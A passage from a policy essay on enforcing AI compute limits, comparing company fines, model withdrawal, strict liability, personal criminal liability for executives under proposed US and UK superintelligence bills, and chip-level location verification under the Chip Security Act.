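Fines are a weak deterrent when an accurate report would cost the developer far more than the fine. For example, a test result might lead customers or officials to demand a delay, and a month's delay might cost the developer $200 million in sales. A $1 million fine would do almost nothing to stop it from leaving the result out. If a future law capped training compute, a developer that broke the cap could gain the entire value of a frontier model, and none of the four maximum fines would be large enough to deter a breach for the most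 valuable models.

The calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. A company known to have broken the rules may lose customers, staff and government contracts, and its managers may care about obeying the law for its own sake. These reasons are strongest for companies that have a reputation to protect.

### Withdrawing the model or the licence

Supporters of firm-level rules argue, with good reason, that comparing a firm's gain from breaking the rules with the fine is not enough, because a regulator can also take away the gain. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

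Suppose the €1 billion in the earlier example is the profit from a model over its commercial life, and the Commission orders its withdrawal after the company has made half of that profit. The company loses the remaining €500 million and pays the €600 million fine, a total of €1.1 billion. The breach is now unprofitable on average if the chance of detection is above 91%. If the order comes when the company has made only a tenth of the profit, the total loss is €1.5 billion and the necessary chance falls to 67%. An early withdrawal order can therefore deter a company more than a larger fine.

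The order covers only the European market, so the company can still sell the model elsewhere or use it internally. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may already have a copy.

Losing a licence can be very costly for a company. An exporter that loses its export privileges loses its lawful foreign sales, which may be worth billions a year to a chip company. AI developers face no equivalent penalty in the United States because no American law requires a revocable licence to train models, though a legislature could pass one. A government could even close a company altogether, a sanction known as the "corporate death penalty", but it may be less willing to use harsher sanctions on a company it relies on.

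### Strict liability

Civil liability lets victims sue even when a regulator has missed the problem. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could use training compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

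Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from general-purpose models they train with more than 10^26 FLOP. The model bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in its defence that the model acted on its own. If it released the weights, it would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions. It could not use contracts to pass the cost on to customers. The bill exempts universities, companies that build on the model and infrastructure providers.

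The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with precautions. It also argues that victims have little hope of proving negligence when the developer holds the evidence about design and training. The second argument is stronger because it makes the company's control of the records a reason for the company to bear the risk. The comparison with explosives is more contestable because explosives have a long record of accidents, while we have very little experience of AI catastrophes.

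Strict liability gives a company a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing $50 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The expected damage falls from $50 million to $25 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million a year. That saving is less than the cost of the safeguard, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

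This problem is worst for the disasters that the bill addresses. Its supporters say that a single AI failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb, and many developers probably could not absorb it either. Compulsory insurance would help up to the policy limit. Strict liability also does not enforce compute rules, since a developer that exceeds a training cap without harming anyone owes nothing. It works better alongside licences and reports than in place of them.

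### The case for a liability shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, took the opposite approach. As introduced in February 2026, the bill would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. The bill defines critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or by a model acting without meaningful human involvement in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

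One serious argument for giving compliant developers a liability shield is that they cannot control everything other people do with their models, and the threat of unlimited claims may push careful companies out of the market while reckless ones stay. A shield also requires companies to show that they complied if they want protection, whereas a regulator seeking a fine must show that they broke the rule. Companies therefore have a reason to keep good records even if they think an inspection is unlikely.

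The drawback is that the bill's liability shield would also protect a merely careless developer. Once the developer had met the conditions, it would have much less financial reason to take a precaution that its own protocol left out. The bill also waives the publication requirements if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from a model it has already evaluated. The shield would also cover the largest harms, where victims most need compensation.

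Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its engrossed text states that the new duties do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law, so a developer that files every report can still face a negligence claim.

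## The case for holding individuals liable

When a company pays a fine, withdraws a model or compensates victims, the people who approved the breach may lose nothing. Advocates of individual liability want those people to face a personal fine, a ban from the industry or prison. This is close to Hamilton's remedy, since a court can order an executive's arrest, at least if the executive is in the country.

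How much individual liability adds to a compute rule depends on what a prosecutor has to prove. Executives who are liable only for breaches they knew about have a reason not to find out about them, while liability for every breach in the company may lead careful people to refuse the job.

### Four designs in existing law

Under the Export Control Reform Act, which underlies US chip licensing, an individual who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Courts generally take "wilfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. If an export manager misreads a chip's specifications and ships it without a licence, the company may face a civil penalty, but the manager has not committed a crime.

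This design suits smuggling cases, such as the prosecutions over servers made by the American company Super Micro, because smugglers usually have to lie in writing. It is much weaker against an executive who avoided asking questions. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but carelessness is not enough. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, introduced in January 2025, would apply the same penalties to people who wilfully break its restrictions, according to CoinGeek.

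American food and drug law goes further and punishes responsible officers without proof of intent. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although nobody had proved that he knew about the shipments. The jury had convicted him but could not agree on whether the company was guilty. The defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975) ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in one of its warehouses. The Court held that the government only had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. An officer can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

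Light penalties help explain why courts accept so little proof. Park was fined $250. A first offence under this law carries at most a year in prison, and judges rarely impose any prison time. Two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, received three months each after a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016 over one judge's dissent. A 20-year sentence on the same evidence would be much harder to defend against a constitutional challenge.

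The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify each periodic financial report. Signing a certification they know to be false carries up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they do so wilfully. Executives who have signed cannot claim that the report was not their responsibility, but prosecutors must still prove what they knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty in a $2.7 billion accounting fraud.

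Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, a bank must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally wanted managers to have to prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before it was used. The usual penalties are fines and bans. After a failed computer migration at the bank TSB locked customers out of their accounts in 2018, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620.

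To compare the designs, suppose a law caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A company uses 1.3 × 10^26 but reports 9 × 10^25. The research director ordered the extra weeks of training, and the chief executive signed the report.

| Design | Likely defendant | What the prosecutor or regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful violation | Research director | She knew the run would pass the cap and that this was illegal |
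| Responsible officer | Chief executive | He had the authority to stop the run and did not |
| Personal certification | Chief executive | The report was false and he knew it when he signed |
| Named manager's duty | Manager listed as responsible for compute | The cap was part of the manager's job, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to stay under it |

A duty on a named manager suits a compute rule quite well, because staying under a cap involves ordinary tasks such as metering the chips, checking the running total and setting an alarm below the limit. A regulator can check whether the manager did these things without having to work out what anyone was thinking. Illinois already has part of this, in the form of a yearly audit of whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of its safety framework, but the state fines the company rather than those staff.

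### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much harsher penalties in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders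 superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

The penalties depend on a person's role. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly break the law, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Employees who are not decision-makers would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. A company could lose its assets and face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

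Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive knew a run was illegal, as export law requires, but would need more than the executive's position, which was enough in *Park*. Under the pause, the risk can mostly be calculated in advance, so an executive who approved the chips and schedule for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations could hardly claim to have missed the risk of passing 10^25.

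The ban on superintelligence would be much harder to prosecute. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across "most domains". This definition is narrower, but a jury would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how many make up "most". A developer may also learn what a model can do only after training it, so an executive could truthfully say that nobody foresaw the result.

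The sponsors say a 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That may justify the severity, but investigators have no test for superintelligence comparable to weighing and testing enriched uranium. The bill partly deals with this by also banning systems with "precursor" characteristics. Some of these, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, are easier to test for, but others, such as the ability to deceive humans, are broad enough to raise the same problem.

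The bill has not left committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, urged her party to make the pause and the ban its top priorities. But unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also probably need enough votes to override a veto by President Trump, since his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before a model's release.

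Some people whom the bill could ban from their profession support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Opponents mostly object to what the bill prohibits, rather than to its penalties. When the sponsors announced the bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the prohibition "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). If ITIF is right, harsher penalties make the bill worse because they make people more likely to obey it.

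### The Sobel bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill shortly before Sanders introduced his. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted Sobel's bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban systems that could seriously damage national security because they can override or evade the human authorities responsible. It would also require their precursors to be monitored and restricted. The bill would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and it would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

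Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning it does not come from the government. Pinsent Masons note that such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

### Why fining the company may not be enough

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1968) gave economists their standard model of deterrence, in which a person weighs the gain from an offense against the expected penalty, as a company facing a fine does. Becker preferred fines to prison for anyone who could pay, because a fine moves money from the offender to the state, while prison costs the state money and wastes the prisoner's work. In this model, prison is useful mainly because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth.

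Suppose an officer of an AI company will earn €20 million in bonuses and shares if an unlawful training run goes ahead, and has a one in six chance of being punished for it. The officer will approve the run unless the penalty would be as bad as losing more than €120 million, because one sixth of €120 million is €20 million. If the officer owns €30 million, a fine that takes everything is an expected loss of only €5 million. Adding a prison sentence to that fine can deter the officer if avoiding prison is worth more than €90 million to him or her.

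A company that wants to obey the law has the same difficulty with its own staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) examine this in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* A large fine on the company gives it a reason to control its employees, but the company can do little more to one who disobeys than dismiss them and sue for what they own. If an engineer with $2 million in savings can secretly sell a model's weights for $10 million, the threat of losing a job and $2 million may not be enough to deter them, but the state can add the threat of prison.

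Personal liability has a different purpose when the company itself wants to break the rules. Kraakman (1984), in *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls*, argues that penalties on managers are most useful where penalties on the company fail, for example because it has too few assets or because the authorities detect too few breaches. A new AI company may be unable to pay a large enough fine, but its chief executive probably fears prison as much as the head of a much richer one.

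The weakness of individual liability is that a company with enough to gain can pay an officer to take the risk. Suppose the officer values the prison sentence at €150 million. A one in six chance of it is equivalent to losing €25 million, which is more than the officer's €20 million gain, so the officer refuses. If the company expects to make €1 billion from the run, it can offer another €10 million. The officer now accepts, and the company still keeps €970 million. The deal would be unprofitable for the company only if the officer valued the penalty at about €6 billion or more.

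Prison is harder for a company to offset than a fine. If a court fines an officer, the company can refund the money and the officer is no worse off. The company can pay an officer for risking prison, but it can't give back the years spent there. No court would enforce a promise of such a payment, and a written promise would be evidence of a conspiracy.

A large training run also takes many people to carry out. Suppose twenty people have to know about the breach, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If that is also the chance of punishment, a sentence that each person considers as bad as losing €150 million now costs each of them about €50 million on average. Paying all twenty to accept that risk would take the company's whole €1 billion.

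This calculation makes assumptions that favour individual liability. Colleagues who own shares in the same company may all stay silent for the same reason, so their decisions are not independent. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, most of the twenty would face an industry ban rather than prison, and a ban could be much less costly for the company to compensate. But the example shows why it helps to penalise people well below the chief executive, or at least to protect and reward them for reporting.

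### Evidence from banks and listed companies

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of personal liability, because governments usually introduce it for a whole industry at once and alongside other reforms. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, avoided this problem by studying bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws protected a wife's assets from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the laws changed. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose if their bank failed.

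Banks run by these better-protected men borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to break lending rules and to renew bad loans to hide losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was largest where the banker's wife was rich, as expected if personal exposure was the cause. This is good evidence that liability changes decisions, although it concerns debts rather than prison. The managers of small nineteenth-century banks also had far more direct control than the head of an AI company has.

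Modern comparisons are harder to interpret. Nevada gives company directors and officers unusually strong protection from lawsuits. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish financial results that they later had to correct. Barzuza and Smith say this is mainly because companies that want lax law choose Nevada. The figure therefore does not show how much the same companies' behaviour would improve under stricter liability.

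The evidence for certification alone is weaker. In the summer of 2002, American regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their companies' accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared companies that certified by the deadline with those that didn't and found no meaningful difference in how investors reacted. Investors may already have known which accounts to trust. The study did not test whether certification prevents fraud in later years.

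Executives who are caught can lose their jobs and go to prison. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs. Prosecutors charged 28% with crimes, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. These figures cover only people whom the authorities identified, so they don't show how likely offenders are to be caught.

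The main evidence on the British regime is what banks say about it. About 95% of the firms surveyed in an evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (2020) said that the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working.

### Scattered knowledge and scapegoats

In a large company, each employee may know too little to be guilty. An engineer might know the FLOP total and a lawyer the legal limit, without either having seen the other's figures. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to convict the bank by adding together what different employees knew, but courts do not convict individuals this way.

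Supporters of individual liability reply that legislators can write the law so that scattered knowledge is less useful as a defense. If the law makes one manager responsible for comparing the FLOP total with the legal limit, failing to compare them is itself the breach. This works only if the duty is specific, because a manager responsible for "safety" in general can always point to something reasonable that they did.

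Naming a manager in advance can also make it easier for a company to arrange a scapegoat. When John Braithwaite interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a 1984 book on the industry's crimes, some described a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". The company would reward him with a safer post after a few years. The British regime makes this harder, because regulators must approve senior managers and can see whether they have real authority. The defence of powerlessness in *Park* should also protect a junior employee with an impressive title. Neither safeguard helps much if the manager has real authority and has accepted the risk for the money.

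### Insurance and replacement staff

American companies often promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched 25 years of cases and found only 13 in which outside directors of public companies had paid anything from their own pockets. Executives may be more exposed, since outside directors are not full-time managers, but the finding shows that people who can legally be sued may still pay little themselves.

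Legislators can forbid companies from reimbursing employees for fines. British financial rules, for example, stop a firm from paying a fine that a regulator imposes on an employee. A company can still raise the employee's salary beforehand, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the raise was meant to cover a fine. Prison sentences and bans from working in the industry avoid this problem, which is a good reason to include at least a ban in any serious compute rule.

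A company can also replace the person it loses. The Sanders–Casar bill would deal with this by dissolving the company as well as punishing its decision-makers. A less drastic option is to punish the decision-makers and withdraw the unlawful model, so that a replacement manager can't profit from it. Bans may work better in AI than in most industries, because relatively few people have run a frontier training project, and a company that loses several of them for ten years may fall behind.

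### Excessive caution

An officer who faces prison for a breach but gains little from a success may be more careful than the public would want. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a manager might stop every run at 7 × 10^24, cancelling lawful research. Others might leave for companies below the threshold or demand more pay. More worryingly, the Sanders–Casar pause would forbid modifying a covered system, so an engineer could hesitate to repair a dangerous flaw unless the rules exempt security fixes.

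Clear duties reduce excessive caution, and compute is unusually easy to define in advance. A law could also protect a manager who used an approved meter and promptly reported any run that exceeded the limit. Excessive caution is a more serious problem for laws that punish people for building a system with forbidden abilities, because no manager can calculate what margin would be safe. Supporters of such bans can reply that they want people to stay well away from those abilities.

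### People outside the country

Individual liability is of little use against someone the police cannot arrest. Many countries do not extradite their own citizens, and extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A country that permits large training runs would therefore not extradite an executive to the United States for breaking a US ban on them.

An indictment can restrict where a person travels. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport in 2018 at the request of the United States. She spent nearly three years fighting extradition before US prosecutors agreed to let her go home. The case made foreign executives take American charges seriously, but it set off a long diplomatic dispute, during which China held two Canadians. A government may also hesitate to charge someone within its reach, such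 as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, if it depends on that person's company.

### Joining personal liability to hardware caps

Some proposals supplement the threat of punishment with technical measures. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 model law that thezvi discusses in *RTFB*, combined civil and criminal liability with hardware monitoring. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, went further in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which anyone may run a model. Controls in the chips would help to enforce both. A cluster running constantly at the rate cap would reach the training cap in about 116 days.

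Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and each responsible company could owe the victims their entire loss. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of weaker or narrower systems would remain under ordinary liability law. The essay is a policy proposal rather than a bill, so legislators would still have to define these categories precisely enough for courts to apply.

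Individual liability and chip-level controls could strengthen each other. If chips need permission to run above a cap, a company can't exceed the cap through an oversight or a misread log. Somebody has to tamper with the hardware or obtain the permission by fraud, and either act would help a prosecutor prove intent. Personal liability also gives technicians a reason to refuse when their employer asks them to tamper with the hardware.

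## The case for building controls into chips

A company that can pay an officer to risk prison can also pay a technician to ignore a compute cap, but a control built into the chip doesn't depend on an employee's compliance. If a processor slows down whenever its holder lacks a valid permission, the holder can't use money or lawyers to avoid the slowdown except by changing the hardware or obtaining the permission.

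Chip-level controls also work without a trial. They apply every time the chip runs, so the chance of getting caught matters much less than it does with fines or prison.

A control built into the chip can also act before a rule is broken. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare this to collecting income tax. An employer can withhold the tax before paying wages, or the tax office can collect it afterwards. A compute cap in hardware works like withholding because it can stop an unlawful training run before there is a finished model to copy.

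Finally, a control built into a chip stays there when the chip goes abroad. An American court cannot send officers into a data centre in Shenzhen, but firmware that an American company wrote still runs on the chips there. This gives a government some influence over people its courts can't fine or imprison.

The case for chip-level controls assumes that they can withstand tampering by an owner who has physical access to the chip. The people who write the firmware and those who hold the keys that sign permissions would also still be worth bribing.

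### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Some proposed controls only report a chip's location or the software it runs to someone outside the data centre, and a person decides how to respond. Others make the chip stop or slow down automatically when a condition isn't met.

A false alarm from a chip that reports violations leads to an enquiry, while a chip that blocks them can halt a lawful company's work by mistake. But a report is useful only if someone can act on it. If a chip turns up in a country that won't cooperate, the exporting government may be able to do little more than block the next shipment to the same buyer. A chip that blocks violations would be of little use to a smuggler from the start.

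Congress is close to requiring chips to come with some form of reporting. Proposals for refusal have not got nearly as far.

### How location verification works

The most developed reporting control is location verification, which checks whether a chip is in the location stated on its export licence. Satellite navigation is poorly suited to this because its signals do not get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

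The method relies on a secret key inside the chip. The chip can use this key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that particular chip. The check then has five steps:

1. The regulator, or a company working for it, sets up a "landmark" server at a known place near the data centre.
2. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
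3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The random number prevents the holder from replaying an old reply. The signature prevents another machine near the server from answering for the chip, unless somebody has extracted the key.

The last step is simple arithmetic:

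maximum distance = delay × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds and the server subtracts that time, the limit falls to 600 km. But a holder who found a way to sign faster could pass the check from farther away, so a cautious regulator would subtract nothing.

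A cautious regulator would also allow for links faster than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at close to 300 km per millisecond, so someone with a chain of microwave towers could answer within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 km away. No technology can extend that distance, because nothing travels faster than light.

A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly because of congestion, an indirect cable route or a program that waits before answering. If a chip licensed for southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away even by radio. It can't be in China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km by fibre, which includes both the building next door to the server and most of China.

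The test can clear a chip, but failing it doesn't show that anyone has smuggled the chip. One fast reply is enough to pass, so the server can repeat the test hundreds of times and keep the shortest delay, which removes most of the effect of ordinary congestion. An honest owner can then pass, and officials can spend their time on the chips that never do.

The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China and about 800 km from Guangzhou, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show which country the chip was in. To rule out China, the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond, and signing alone may take longer. An inspector would probably have to visit chips in such places.

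Location checks are cheap if these practical problems stay manageable. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the higher figure is roughly the price of 400 H100s at around $30,000 each. Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary cloud servers as landmarks.

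### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a matching bill in the House. The act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military.

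The name suggests a device inside the chip, but the bill allows much more than that. A draft by Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, lists four ways to comply:

- Inspectors make periodic visits to the approved site and count the chips.
- An American company, or its subsidiary, periodically certifies that it can account for every chip, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them.
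- A trusted landmark server checks the location by exchanging signals with the chip.
- The exporter uses another method that the Commerce Department accepts as showing the location with significant confidence.

The committee rewrote the Chip Security Act before approving it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the approved version still offers about four options and lets the Commerce Department choose among them. If the department chose audits or certification, the law would mainly impose a duty on firms, and the chips could stay unchanged.

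Huizenga's 2025 draft also states that it does not require a kill switch, a geofence that disables chips outside a permitted area, or location hardware, so it is a reporting measure even when an exporter uses the chip itself to comply. It covers only chips marketed for AI data centres.

The duty to report diversion changed between the two versions. Under the 2025 draft, a licence holder must tell BIS if it obtains credible information that a chip has moved, changed hands or been tampered with. An exporter that never asks will rarely obtain such information. The March version, which Rehman quotes, requires a report if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, the mechanism still can't confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. This is an improvement on Hamilton's test of inaction, because the exporter must report a chip that doesn't respond.

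The 2025 draft would require "location verification", while the June 2026 text (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The later wording also fits what delay checks can prove, since a server in Singapore can often rule out that a chip is in China without finding its exact location.

Rehman, who has no legal background, makes two reasonable criticisms of the March version. It calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so a dishonest owner could borrow or return chips before the auditors arrive. It is also slow, giving Commerce a year to require the first mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Commerce would have two years from enactment to study better mechanisms and another two to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might not be required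 until December 2027 and stronger ones until the end of 2030, though Commerce could move faster.

The government's costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending of about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That figure excludes spending by exporters and their customers.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported in July that Senate leaders would add it to their version, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that all three were in the Senate text by November, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed them.

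On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve including the three bills in the final package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills had undergone minimal changes. The Chip Security Act was therefore very likely to become law, but Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package.

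### The industry's objections

Chip companies have argued that the technology is not ready. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other trade bodies asked the House committee for a full feasibility study before it passed any requirement. Critics of the bill also point out that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years.

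Supporters reply that location checks need new firmware, not a new chip. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. The bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

On balance, the supporters are right that a check can work, but a successful demonstration doesn't show how it would perform on a very large number of chips. If a system tested a million chips a day and 0.1% of the compliant ones failed because of network faults, officials would receive about 1,000 false alarms every day. Requiring a chip to fail three days running would almost eliminate false alarms if each day's failures were independent, but a broken cable can cut off a whole data centre for a week. This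 is why the repair period in the March version matters, and regulators will have to set its length by experience.

The industry's other main objection is that controls would reduce sales. The former congressman who wrote the Townhall column voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no American parts and so escaped the rules. He fears that customers will turn to Chinese chips in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

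The satellite comparison is only partly convincing. The 1998 law put a whole product under much stricter licensing, and the column criticizes three bills together, two of which would restrict sales directly. The Chip Security Act on its own mostly adds a check on chips already under export controls. Its sponsors argue that reliable checks could increase sales, because officials could approve larger shipments to countries they now distrust. Huizenga's draft offers faster licensing for chips with improved mechanisms and lets the government waive requirements if foreign chips undermine them.

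But customers may distrust a chip that reports its location, even if the report reveals very little. Nvidia resisted the idea for this reason, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Chinese officials have raised similar suspicions. Delay checks address most of the technical worry because they need no kill switch and do not expose the data on the chip. The feature may still hurt sales, since buyers with a choice of suppliers can choose a chip without it.

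### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia changed its policy and announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customer sites in person. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate about how the company's chips had reached China.

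Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to help customers monitor large numbers of chips. A small program, which the customer installs on each server, collects data such as temperature, power use and faults and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can read the server's state but can't change its settings.

Fleet Intelligence can also perform attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software. The chip measures its firmware and signs the result with a key that Nvidia can recognise. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The tool runs this check daily or on demand. According to Nvidia, attestation works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the older H100 and H200 can send health data but not this proof.

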